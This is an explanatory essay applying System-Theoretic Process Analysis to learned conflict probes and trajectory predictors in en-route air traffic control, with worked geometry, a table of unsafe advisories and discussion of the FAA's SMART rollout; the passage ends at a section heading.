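# Hazard analysis of learned conflict detection and trajectory prediction in air traffic control

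## What conflict probes and trajectory predictors do, and what changes when they are learned

Conflict detection in air traffic control means predicting that two aircraft will come too close. Controllers do much of this by eye, and they have had software to help for several decades. Conventional software computes each aircraft's future path from its flight plan, the physics of flight and a wind forecast. Learned software is trained on recordings of past traffic to predict the path or to produce the warning directly. Both kinds can miss a danger or warn of one that does not exist, but the causes differ and have to be found in different ways. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control and not only of components, can be used to find them. It requires an accurate description of what the software computes and who acts on the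 result.

### How a sector controller keeps aircraft apart

Control centres divide the sky between airports into sectors, and two controllers usually manage each one. One watches the radar display and talks to the pilots. The other plans ahead, agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each flight will cross the boundary. Both must keep aircraft apart by at least the separation minimum, which in en-route radar airspace is commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft lose separation only when both distances are too small at the same time, so one may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them.

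A conflict is a predicted loss of the separation minimum if nobody acts. Controllers nearly always act, so most conflicts never lead to an observable loss of separation, which matters a good deal when software learns from the record.

To resolve a conflict, the controller changes one aircraft's heading, height or speed, and the earlier the change, the smaller it can be. Two jets flying straight at each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If one of them turns about 7 degrees five minutes before they would meet, they will pass 5 nautical miles apart. One minute before, it would have to turn about 36 degrees, even ignoring the time the controller needs to speak, the pilot to respond and the aircraft to bank. Conflict software exists mainly to help controllers make this decision earlier.

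### Three layers of software

A trajectory predictor estimates an aircraft's future position, height and time along its route. Other tools use its output, and it gives no warnings itself. A conflict probe, or medium-term conflict detection, compares predicted trajectories and lists conflicts several minutes ahead so that controllers can plan around them. Short-term conflict alert (STCA), called Conflict Alert in the US, is a last-resort warning that two aircraft are about to lose separation.

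| Layer | Look-ahead | Main inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory predictor | A few minutes up to the rest of the flight | Flight plan, controllers' instructions, radar track, aircraft performance model, wind forecast | To supply future positions to other tools |
| Conflict probe | Several minutes, commonly up to about 20 | Predicted trajectories of all aircraft in and near the sector | To leave time for an orderly resolution |
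| Short-term conflict alert | About two minutes or less | Mainly radar tracks: present position, height and speed | To prompt immediate action |

STCA mostly extends each aircraft's present motion in a straight line and makes little use of the flight plan. This method is crude and may produce a warning about an aircraft that is about to level off, but a wrong flight plan or a bad wind forecast has little effect on it. A conflict probe depends on both, so evidence about one layer may not carry over to the other. Many airliners also carry their own collision avoidance equipment, which works directly between aircraft without going through the controller's tools.

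### A conventional prediction, step by step

The calculation starts from the flight plan. The software turns the filed route into a chain of points and updates it with any instructions the controller has entered since, such as a new cruising height or a shortcut to a later point. If the controller gives an instruction by radio but does not enter it, the software keeps predicting the old route.

Next comes the aircraft performance model, a set of equations and tables for each aircraft type. Its core is usually an energy balance:

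(T − D) · V = m·g · dh/dt + m·V · dV/dt

Here T is thrust, D is drag, V is airspeed, m is mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is height. The left side is the power left over after overcoming drag, and the right side divides it between climbing and speeding up. The ground system rarely has the aircraft's true mass and uses a typical value for the type instead, so a heavily loaded aircraft climbs more slowly than predicted. An error of 500 feet per minute in the climb rate amounts to 2,000 feet after four minutes, twice the vertical minimum. Climbing and descending traffic is therefore much harder to predict than level traffic.

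The software then adds the forecast wind to the airspeed to get ground speed, and steps the aircraft forward in time along its route. This produces a trajectory, which is a list of positions, heights and times.

The conflict probe takes these trajectories in pairs. With 200 aircraft there are 19,900 pairs, so a coarse filter first discards those that plainly cannot meet. For the rest, the probe finds the closest point of approach. If **r** is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and **v** its relative velocity, then on a straight stretch the two are closest at

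t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them at that moment is |**r** + **v**t|. The probe compares that distance with a threshold, normally 5 nautical miles plus some allowance for error, checks the heights over the same period, and lists the pair if both are too small.

Suppose aircraft A flies east at 480 knots and is 80 nautical miles short of a crossing point. Aircraft B flies north towards the same point at the same height and speed and is 76 miles short of it. The formula puts the closest approach 9.75 minutes ahead, at 2.8 miles, and the probe lists a conflict. If B's true ground speed is 510 knots because the wind is 30 knots more favourable than forecast, the closest approach is 6.2 miles and there is no loss of separation. Whether the probe lists this pair depends on the wind and the size of the allowance. With a larger allowance, the probe catches more real conflicts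 but also lists more pairs that would have passed safely.

The same 30 knots would move an aircraft by only one mile over the two minutes of an STCA warning. Prediction error grows with look-ahead, which causes most of the difficulty in conflict detection.

### Which steps learning replaces

A learned tool is a conflict probe or trajectory predictor whose behaviour comes from recorded data and not from explicit rules or physical equations. To build a learned trajectory predictor, engineers collect an archive of radar tracks, flight plans and weather, and cut it into examples. Each example pairs the situation at one moment, x, with what the aircraft did in the following minutes, y. They choose a flexible function f, often a neural network, with a large number of adjustable parameters θ, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the average error small:

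minimise (1/N) · Σ |f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ|²

In operation the function takes the present situation and returns future positions. Nothing in it need correspond to thrust, drag or mass.

Learned predictors are attractive because recorded traffic contains regularities that flight plans leave out. If controllers in a sector nearly always let aircraft cut a corner, a learned predictor assumes the shortcut from the start, while a conventional one follows the filed route until someone enters the change. The learned prediction is usually more accurate, but it is less accurate when the controller keeps the aircraft on the filed route.

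Minimising squared error also pulls the output towards an average. If half the recorded flights passed a storm on the left and half on the right, the single path with the lowest squared error runs through the middle of the storm, where no aircraft flew. Designers can avoid this by having the function return several possible paths with probabilities, but then someone has to decide how the conflict probe should use them.

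Learned components may be used at different points in the calculation, so the term "AI conflict detection" is too vague for hazard analysis. The table lists the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Source of the future positions | Source of the conflict decision |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Flight plan, performance model, wind | Closest approach against a fixed threshold |
| Learned trajectory | Function trained on past tracks | Closest approach against a fixed threshold |
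| Learned conflict decision | Flight plan, performance model, wind | Function trained to separate real conflicts from harmless pairs |
| Both learned | Function trained on past tracks, possibly never shown as a path | Trained function, often giving a probability |

In milder versions, a learned model may estimate a single quantity, such as the aircraft's likely mass or route, while a physics-based model computes the rest of the trajectory. The neural-network route predictor at the Maastricht control centre and the surrogate trajectory models developed in the United Kingdom both concern trajectory prediction rather than conflict detection.

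When only the trajectory prediction is learned, an analyst can still draw the predicted path on a map, see where it went wrong and check the conflict geometry by hand. When the conflict decision is learned, the analyst can no longer check it by hand. If a single learned function does both steps, it may produce only a number for each pair of aircraft, with no intermediate path to inspect.

Training a function to detect conflicts also requires engineers to label which past pairs of aircraft were real conflicts, but controllers resolved nearly all of those conflicts, so the record shows the aircraft passing safely. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the controller, typically by running a trajectory predictor from a moment before the instruction. The learned tool then inherits that predictor's errors. If engineers label the pairs from the recorded outcomes instead,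 the function may learn to rate a dangerous geometry as safe because controllers have always resolved it.

### What follows from learning

The behaviour of a learned tool depends on the traffic it was trained on. A function trained on a year of scheduled airline flights will have had little training data on military formations, rare aircraft types or the evacuation of airspace around a storm, but it will still return an answer for them. Conventional tools also have gaps, such as an aircraft type with no entry in the performance tables. An engineer can find a missing entry by reading the tables, but there is no comparable list of the situations a learned function covers badly, so they have to be found by testing.

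An error in a learned tool cannot be traced to a faulty rule. When a conventional probe misses a conflict, an investigator can rerun the calculation from the logs and will often find one wrong or missing input, such as the wind, the mass or an instruction that nobody entered. The investigator can also rerun a learned tool, and with the same inputs and parameters it should give the same wrong answer, but the rerun does not reveal a line of the program or a table entry that someone could correct. Some techniques estimate which inputs most affected an output, and these can suggest a cause but cannot identify a faulty rule. The usual remedy is to train the tool on more or different data, which may also change its output in cases unrelated to the error.

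Finally, a tool's performance can change even when its software does not. Suppose that a centre moves an arrival route 15 miles to the south. A conventional predictor follows the new route as soon as the new route data are loaded. A learned predictor may keep bending its paths towards the old route until engineers retrain it, and a check for software changes would not reveal the problem. Conventional tools can also become less accurate without a software change, since wind forecasts can get worse and airlines can change the speeds at which their aircraft climb. Learned tools are much more exposed, because past traffic is the basis of their predictions rather than a correction to them.

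### SMART and the state of learned prediction in late 2026

The main test of AI-based prediction in US air traffic management at the end of 2026 is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planning system. The FAA both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. Early on, the trade publication The Air Current reported that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford was personally leading the project and that Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for it.

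Air Space Intelligence won, and the FAA's announcement of 22 June 2026, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), covers two connected products. Flow Management Data and Services will be the new data backbone of the FAA's national Command Center, where managers balance demand for airspace against its capacity. SMART, an enhancement within that product, is meant to coordinate schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart. The FAA planned to begin operations in the autumn.

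The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September, as planned (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). The system combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, and FAA staff must review its recommendations. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres in November, and puts the wider contract at $875 million over 12 years.

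So far the FAA has reported only that flights rerouted with SMART's help each saved, on average, 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel, and that there were 180 of them. That is fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days between the launch and the FAA's statement of 10 November. These efficiency figures do not show how often predictions were wrong or how many recommendations staff rejected, so they provide very little evidence about the safety of learned prediction.

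On 9 October, before the FAA announced the expansion, more than two dozen members of Congress asked it to suspend the Washington rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. If the 90 days began with the launch, they had not ended when the FAA announced the expansion, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that the controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation.

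On 13 November a telecommunications failure led the FAA to halt departures across the country for more than four hours, and reporters asked whether SMART had played a part. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it could not have, because SMART is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems American controllers use to manage traffic near airports and en route, respectively. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in ageing equipment, though the investigation was still open.

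### Two accounts of what SMART is for

Officials' descriptions of the tool have differed. While the three companies were still competing, Duffy said that a controller would receive a notice suggesting a slight change to one aircraft's path, and could remove the conflict "an hour and a half, two hours before the conflict even happens". AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, which quotes him, contrasts the plan with existing tools that focus on near-term separation. Read literally, his statement describes a conflict probe that the sector controller would use, with a look-ahead several times longer than usual.

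The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a planning layer in which airlines and the FAA use a shared forecast to settle routes and departure times before flights leave. It states that controllers remain responsible for separation. Two of the competing companies, Thales and Air Space Intelligence, told Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*) in May that the project would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions. *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, as saying in April, "Humans will separate airplanes." Daniels added that what had been missing was a system to help manage the airspace before the day begins. The union's later complaint, that it was left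 out of the work, does not contradict this.

In an interview for CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Duffy also described a planning use for AI, spotting congestion 45 days out and moving some flights by five, seven or ten minutes. Daleo reports in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that other officials imagined forecasts up to six months ahead.

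Part of the trouble is that "conflict" has two meanings. In the June announcement, Bedford referred to thousands of "scheduling conflicts" a day that end up as delays. These occur when too many flights are due to use the same airspace or runway at once. The other kind of conflict is a predicted loss of separation between two particular aircraft. A tool may be good at finding scheduling conflicts and useless for predicting losses of separation.

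The size of prediction errors is another reason to doubt the literal reading of the two-hour remark. A persistent ground-speed error of only 10 knots puts an aircraft 20 nautical miles from its predicted position after two hours, four times the 5-mile separation minimum. A flight that leaves the gate ten minutes late will be about 80 miles behind its predicted position at cruising speed. With errors of that size, a warning about a specific pair of aircraft would be unreliable, but a forecast that 30 aircraft will be due in a sector that can handle 20 may well hold up, because it depends much less on each aircraft's exact position.

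The way SMART's recommendations reach facilities also supports the view that it is a planning tool. Ryan describes specialists in Washington who analyse SMART's data and forward scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Virginia. The Command Center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. This process is far too slow for resolving conflicts between aircraft already in a sector. The FAA and its contractor have an interest in reassuring the public about the role of AI, so their general statements deserve some caution, but this process and the lack of a link to ERAM are concrete arrangements that fit a planning tool.

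SMART could still move closer to being a conflict probe. The FAA intends it to update its recommendations through the day as conditions change, and the companion data system is to model local reroutes around severe weather in real time, which brings both closer to dealing with flights already in the air. A version that sent notices straight to sector controllers, as Duffy described, would in effect be a conflict probe and would need the same analysis. The present version affects that analysis less directly. It changes routes and departure times, and therefore the mix of traffic that reaches each sector, but any learned probe working in that sector was trained on traffic from before those changes.

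## Setting up the analysis and listing the unsafe advisories

An analyst using STPA starts from the accidents to prevent and works back to the commands, warnings and omissions that could lead to them. Nancy Leveson developed the method at MIT from an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a common example of an accident in which no part failed. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, explains that the footpad sensors picked up vibration as the legs unfolded during the descent, and that the computer treated the brief signal as a touchdown and shut off the engine. The lander crashed, although the sensors and the computer met their specifications. A conflict probe can likewise miss a conflict while the radar, the software and the display all work as designed.

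STPA has four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Model the control structure: who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions. These are commands that lead to a hazard because someone gives them, fails to give them, or gives them at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time.
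4. Identify the loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe one could fail to take effect.

Analysts often repeat these steps. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to machine-learned systems, gives an example in which designers add an automatic warning because pilots judge distances unreliably. The warning system, like a learned conflict probe, then becomes part of the control structure and can go wrong too, so the analysts have to repeat the process.

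Two STPA terms have different meanings in air traffic control. In STPA, a "controller" is anything that gives commands, including software, and "hazard" has a slightly different meaning from the FAA's. *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results* (Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar, 2013) describes how one MIT team avoided the first problem by using "control agent" for the general sense. The same convention applies below, where "controller" always means a person who controls air traffic.

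### The example probe, its losses and its hazards

The example is an invented en-route conflict probe. A function trained on recorded flights predicts the path of every aircraft in and near the sector for the next 15 minutes. The probe then applies a fixed rule to each pair of paths, alerting when the two aircraft are predicted to be less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically at the same time. To keep the example simple, these thresholds include no allowance for prediction error.

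Each alert appears on the planning controller's display with the two call signs, the time left and the predicted minimum distance. It stays there while the prediction is below both thresholds. In this first design, the probe shows neither a measure of confidence nor a suggested solution.

The analysis covers two losses:

- **L-1:** People are killed or injured.
- **L-2:** An aircraft is destroyed or damaged.

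Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, use essentially the same losses. They define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are at their worst, and their first hazard is a violation of minimum separation. They also list loss of control and flight into the ground, which a probe for cruising traffic affects much less. An unnecessary turn could, however, take an aircraft somewhere dangerous, so the example has two hazards:

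- **H-1:** Two aircraft violate the separation minimum.
- **H-2:** An aircraft enters severe weather or airspace that is closed to it.

Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that aircraft must keep the separation minimum. A missed alert or an overloaded controller can lead to H-1, but neither is itself a hazard in this sense, and both come into the analysis later. Short-term conflict alert and the aircraft's own collision avoidance equipment remain in service, but because the definition of a hazard assumes the worst conditions, the analyst does not count on them to make up for a bad advisory.

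Harkleroad and colleagues point out that the choice of losses affects the whole analysis that follows. If delay and wasted fuel were listed as losses, every unnecessary turn would count as harm. With only L-1 and L-2, an unnecessary turn matters only when it brings an aircraft close to another one or into bad weather, or when it takes up attention that a controller needed elsewhere. An organisation that runs air traffic control might reasonably add delay to the list of losses.

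### Who controls what

The control structure has two loops. In the faster one, which runs in minutes, the probe sends alerts to the planning controller. If an alert looks real, the planning controller can agree a different entry height with the neighbouring sector or ask the radar controller, who talks to the pilots, to act. An alert may have to pass through two controllers and a flight crew before any aircraft changes its flight path. The radar controller hears the pilots read the instruction back and sees the result on the radar display.

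The probe gets its own information from radar tracks, flight plans, wind forecasts and whatever instructions the controllers remember to enter.

The slower loop takes weeks or months. A team of engineers chooses the training data, trains the function, tests it and releases new versions. The team also decides when to retrain and whether to limit the probe to certain kinds of traffic. It monitors the probe's performance through recorded tracks, alert logs and controllers' complaints, but gets little feedback on missed conflicts because controllers usually spot and resolve those unaided.

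Every control agent has a process model and a control algorithm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines these as the agent's beliefs about what it controls and its logic for making decisions. For a person, the process model is a mental model. The planning controller's mental model includes beliefs about the aircraft and the probe, such as the belief that an empty conflict list means no conflicts will occur in the next 15 minutes. The engineers' beliefs about the probe's error rates may be out of date.

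### Treating an alert as a command or as information

An analyst can enter the probe's alert in this structure as feedback or as a control action. Feedback is the more natural choice, because the probe cannot issue instructions and the controllers remain responsible for separation. Fleming and Leveson treat a comparable device, which warns when an aircraft strays from its agreed path, as a sensor. If the alert is feedback, the unsafe control action is the radar controller's instruction, or the lack of one, and a missing alert appears only in step 4, as one of the causes of that unsafe action.

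The alternative is to treat the probe as a control agent whose "command" directs the planning controller's attention to a pair of aircraft. This overstates the probe's authority, since a control diagram normally places the agent with more authority above the one it controls.

The example nevertheless treats the alert as a control action. Each kind of bad alert then gets its own row in step 3, and step 4 separates how the probe can produce a bad alert from how a good alert can fail to lead to safe action. These two kinds of failure need different remedies, often from different people. Treating the alert as feedback should lead to the same scenarios, but less directly. A full analysis would also list the radar controller's unsafe instructions, including those unrelated to the probe.

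The four headings apply whether an advisory is treated as a control action or as feedback. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explicitly includes feedback among the things that can be unsafe under them.

### The table of unsafe advisories

Thomas uses a fixed format for unsafe control actions, which consists of the control agent, whether it provides the action, the action itself, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because an alert is unsafe only in some circumstances. In the table, the agent is always the probe. The third column gives the reason for each entry, a practice Hobbs and colleagues also follow.

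| STPA heading | Unsafe advisory and its context | Why it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | **UA-1:** No alert for two aircraft that will lose separation within 15 minutes if nobody acts | The controllers may not notice the conflict themselves | H-1 |
| Not provided | **UA-2:** No alert when a newly entered instruction puts an aircraft in conflict with a third one | The controllers may take the silence as approval of the new path | H-1 |
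| Provided when wrong | **UA-3:** Alert for two aircraft that would pass safely | A controller may turn one of them towards other traffic or a storm, or neglect a real conflict | H-1, H-2 |
| Provided when wrong | **UA-4:** Alert for a conflict that the controllers already have in hand | It takes up attention and may teach controllers to ignore alerts | H-1 |
| Provided when wrong | **UA-5:** Alert for a real conflict, but with the wrong time or minimum distance | The controllers may choose a change that is too small or comes too late | H-1 |
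| Too early, too late or out of order | **UA-6:** First alert for a real conflict less than five minutes before the loss of separation | Too little time remains for an orderly resolution | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | **UA-7:** Alert near the 15-minute limit for a conflict that depends on a climb not yet begun | A controller may act on a weak prediction, or dismiss the alert and not look again | H-1 |
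| Too early, too late or out of order | **UA-8:** Alert for a distant conflict placed above one for an urgent conflict | The controller may deal with them in the wrong order | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | **UA-9:** Alert disappears while the conflict still exists | The controller may conclude that the conflict has gone | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | **UA-10:** Alert remains after the controllers have resolved the conflict | A controller may make a second, unnecessary change or stop trusting alerts | H-1, H-2 |

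The five minutes in UA-6 is a placeholder. A real centre would work out the figure from the time its controllers need to assess a conflict, coordinate and speak to the pilots, plus the time the aircraft needs to respond.

Some entries overlap. Harkleroad and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier analysis, where a late enough instruction was equivalent to none, so UA-1 and UA-6 need a rule to separate them. In the example, a conflict counts as missed if no alert appears before separation is lost, and as late if the first alert appears in the last five minutes before the loss. Without such a rule, two analysts could count the same event differently and report different rates of missed alerts.

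The table leaves out the slower loop. The engineers do not issue alerts, but they can make unsafe decisions under the same headings, all of which lead to H-1:

- **M-1, not provided:** The team does not retrain or restrict the probe after changed traffic, data or procedures have raised its error rates.
- **M-2, provided when wrong:** The team releases a new version that is worse than the old one in some kinds of traffic.
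- **M-3, too late:** The team retrains the probe only after months of work with the higher error rates.
- **M-4, stopped too soon:** The team stops checking a new version before it has been through a season of summer storms.

The analysis covers an undetected performance shift under M-1. Withdrawing the probe during operations can also be unsafe.

### From an unsafe advisory to loss scenarios

Step 4 used to rely heavily on the analyst's imagination. Thomas quotes the complaint that step 3 worked well but "the scenario process feels ad-hoc", and offers a more structured method that divides the scenarios for each unsafe control action into four classes, according to where in the control loop the problem arises. In the example, the probe is the control agent, and the controllers who act on its alerts are treated as the controlled process.

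| Class | UA-1: no alert for a real conflict | UA-3: alert for a pair that would pass safely |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe behaviour of the probe | The inputs describe both flights correctly, but the probe does not alert | The inputs describe both flights correctly, but the probe alerts |
| 2. Unsafe inputs | The inputs do not show the conflict, for instance because nobody entered an instruction | The inputs wrongly suggest a conflict, for instance because they still contain a cancelled climb |
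| 3. Unsafe path to the controller | The probe alerts, but the alert does not reach the planning controller, perhaps because another window covers it | The probe does not alert, but an old alert is still on the display |
| 4. Unsafe response | The alert reaches the planning controller, but no effective instruction follows | No alert appears, but a controller moves an aircraft as if there had been one |

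In classes 3 and 4, the analyst assumes that the probe acted correctly and looks for ways the same unsafe result could still occur. An analyst who studied only the probe's accuracy would miss these scenarios. The timing and duration entries work similarly. For UA-6, for example, class 3 covers an alert that the probe issues in time but the display shows late.

Ten unsafe advisories and four classes give 40 starting scenarios. The analyst then looks for specific causes of each, both with and without a component failure, by asking people who know the system or by going through a general model of a control agent. Thomas reports that specialists in one real project needed less than 15 minutes to suggest causes for one class. At that rate, a first pass through all 40 scenarios would take them less than ten hours.

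Class 1 scenarios are harder to analyse for a learned probe. Thomas's general model separates how an agent interprets its inputs, what it believes and how it decides. With a conventional probe, an analyst can check each of these in the program. In the example, the analyst can still do this for the fixed conflict rule but not for the learned function. To explain a bad prediction, the analyst has to look at which flights were in the training data and what the training procedure was set to minimise. A class 1 scenario therefore usually leads the analyst from the fast loop to the engineers' decisions in the slow one.

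Thomas states that in every application so far, the method has uncovered critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked, including flaws in aircraft control systems that were already certified. He also acknowledges that it has more rules and takes longer to teach. Thomas is describing a method he developed, and its successes are not evidence of how many scenarios it missed.

### Published analyses of similar systems

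Interest in STPA for air traffic control grew partly from doubts about older methods. In *Safety Sufficiency for NextGen*, a Boeing study for NASA, Xu, Ulrey and colleagues (2013) examined plans for automation to help controllers separate aircraft. They concluded that existing American methods did not appear sufficient, because those methods could not fully account for how the parts would interact, and that certification mostly dealt with each component separately.

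The closest precedent for the example probe is an analysis from the same year by Leveson's group at MIT, which studied a planned tool that would give controllers speed advisories for spacing aircraft. The tool was conventional rather than learned. According to Harkleroad and colleagues, the group identified 43 unsafe control actions and nine high-level safety constraints, each of which would expand into 30 to 60 detailed requirements. Some of the problems would apply equally to a conflict probe. The tool might not receive flight plan changes or the headings that controllers had given. Controllers might wrongly believe that the tool had checked its advisories for conflicts, or that an aircraft without an advisory needed no change of speed.

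Fleming and Leveson used a relative of STPA, designed for early concepts, to analyse a broader plan in which aircraft would follow agreed paths in space and time. Controllers would have to keep aircraft apart and on their agreed paths, but they might return an aircraft to a path that had a conflict on it. One resulting requirement was that a separation alert must be more prominent than a path alert when both appear. A traditional analysis of the same plan had given "human error" as the cause of a comparable hazard, which is of little use to a designer. Fleming and Leveson chose this comparison themselves, so it may favour their method.

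The nearest example for learned software in aviation is an STPA by Hobbs and colleagues of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A separate safety system inspects the network's commands before they take effect and changes any that would lead to a collision or take the aircraft out of the test area. A safety pilot on board can also take over at any time. This arrangement does not transfer easily to a conflict probe, because a missed alert leaves nothing to inspect unless a second system is also looking for conflicts.

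A search of research preprints from 2024 onwards found no STPA of a learned decision-support tool for air traffic control, including any learned conflict probe in service. The search did not cover publications by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, or SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme. Such an analysis may exist there or in a supplier's confidential safety documents.

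### The evaluation by aviation authorities

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) is the broadest official examination of STPA in aviation. About 20 FAA specialists, along with experts from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA, learned the method and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They then compared their results with those assessments and with safety problems found in service that neither they nor the original analysts had known about.

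The participants reported finding real flaws that the standard assessments had overlooked. All of them said STPA was better at identifying critical assumptions about human behaviour and automation. Most believed it would have been more reliable than current practice at catching the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

The evaluation is better evidence than a collection of success stories because it withheld the known problems until the end. But its main findings are survey answers from people who had just taken a course in STPA, and one of STPA's leading developers co-wrote the report. The authorities did not adopt the answers as official positions, and the project did not test STPA on a complete certification. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. The FAA offices listed as taking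 part all belong to its aircraft certification service, not to the organisation that runs air traffic control. The evaluation therefore supports using STPA on complex automation in general, but gives little direct evidence about controllers' tools.

### What STPA does not supply

Harkleroad and colleagues made their review at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, to help the FAA decide whether to use STPA. They disclosed that the laboratory had a contract with the MIT group whose work they were assessing. They recommended the method as an additional tool for finding hazards early in a design, but not as a replacement for the FAA's existing safety process. They also identified several things that STPA does not supply:

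- **A set route from scenarios to requirements.** The first steps seemed repeatable, but the last one depended on expert judgement. One requirement specified how accurately aircraft must broadcast their positions, and the reviewers could not tell where the figures came from.
- **Priorities.** All the requirements had the same rank.
- **A check for duplicates and contradictions.** Different unsafe control actions often led to the same requirement.
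- **A distinction between old and new risks.** The method did not separate requirements that the new tool created from those that already applied.
- **Probabilities.** The FAA's safety process requires an estimate of likelihood, and STPA does not produce one.
- **A guarantee of completeness.** The group had not specifically considered that the new advisories might cover other information on the controller's screen.

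The table of unsafe advisories above has the same gap as the last item. Its ten entries concern the information an alert gives the controller about a pair of aircraft, so they omit an alert that hides another aircraft's label. Someone who knew the display well would probably think of this case, which supports the reviewers' point that STPA depends on expert knowledge as much as other methods do.

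STPA's proponents do not seem to have answered the review point by point, but later work addresses some of its criticisms. Thomas's method makes the scenario step more regular and adds a stage for finding solutions to each scenario. It suggests where to look, such as adding feedback or changing an agent's responsibilities, but specialists still have to choose among the solutions and supply any numbers. Two studies of electric air taxis address other gaps. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) deals with setting priorities, and *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) deals with handling large numbers of requirements.

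Proponents of STPA regard its omission of probabilities as deliberate. Participants in the authorities' evaluation argued that new technology often has no history from which to calculate failure rates, and that putting a number on human performance is misleading. Harkleroad and colleagues partly agree, and describe STPA and probabilistic assessment as complementary. The argument is only half convincing for a learned probe, because engineers can estimate how often it misses conflicts by running it on recorded traffic, even though the reconstructed conflicts are imperfect. It is much harder to estimate how often controllers will catch the conflicts it misses. STPA can identify UA-1 as something to measure, but an authority cannot learn from it whether UA-1 will happen once a week or once in ten years.

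The hardest disagreement to settle is about the team's skill. Thomas and Van Houdt write that an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator and that its success is limited without one. That may well be true, but it also makes it easy to blame any poor result on the team rather than the method. A fair test would have separate teams analyse the same system with different methods, without seeing each other's work. Harkleroad and colleagues knew of no such comparison in 2013, and the authorities' evaluation only partly met these conditions.

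## Tracing missed and late alerts to their causes

In the table of unsafe advisories, UA-1 and UA-2 are missed alerts and UA-6 is a late alert. All three share most of their causes. An error that suppresses an alert at 15 minutes may last until separation is lost, so that the alert is missed. But predictions usually improve as the aircraft get closer, so the error may instead shrink enough for the alert to appear late.

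### A conflict hidden by a 30-second error

Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, at the same height and at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. Their tracks cross at right angles. If A is *a* miles short of the crossing point and B is *b* miles short, the general formula for the closest approach reduces to a miss distance of

d = |a − b| / √2

Suppose A has 5.66 miles further to go than B. They will pass 4 miles apart, which is a loss of separation. But the learned function predicts that A will reach the crossing point 30 seconds later than it will. A flies 4 miles in that time, so the predicted difference is 9.66 miles and the predicted miss distance is 6.8 miles. This is above the probe's threshold of 5 miles, so the probe shows no alert.

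The controllers cannot see that a small error would change the answer. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy note in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* that traditional medium-term conflict detection usually works from a single predicted path for each aircraft and ignores the uncertainty in the aircraft's movement. The example probe also uses a single path and ignores this uncertainty, although it predicts the path with a learned model.

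Whether a timing error hides a conflict depends on its direction as well as its size. If the function had predicted A 30 seconds early, the probe would have shown a miss distance of 1.2 miles, and the controllers would have received an alert that exaggerated the danger (UA-5). An error of only 11 seconds in the other direction is enough to hide this conflict, whereas it would take 53 seconds to hide a conflict between two aircraft on course to collide. The larger the true miss distance, the smaller the error needed to hide the conflict. If true miss distances are spread evenly between 0 and 5 miles, and errors in either direction are equally likely, a 30-second error hides about 28% of conflicts of this kind.

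The same error can also produce a late alert. Suppose the function keeps predicting that A will fly 16 knots slower than it does. Its prediction of A's position 15 minutes ahead is then off by 4 miles, but this position error shrinks as the crossing approaches, and the predicted miss distance drops below 5 miles about five minutes before the loss of separation. The alert then appears at the limit set in UA-6. With a speed error of 32 knots, it appears a little over two minutes before the loss of separation.

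### What a function learns from recorded traffic

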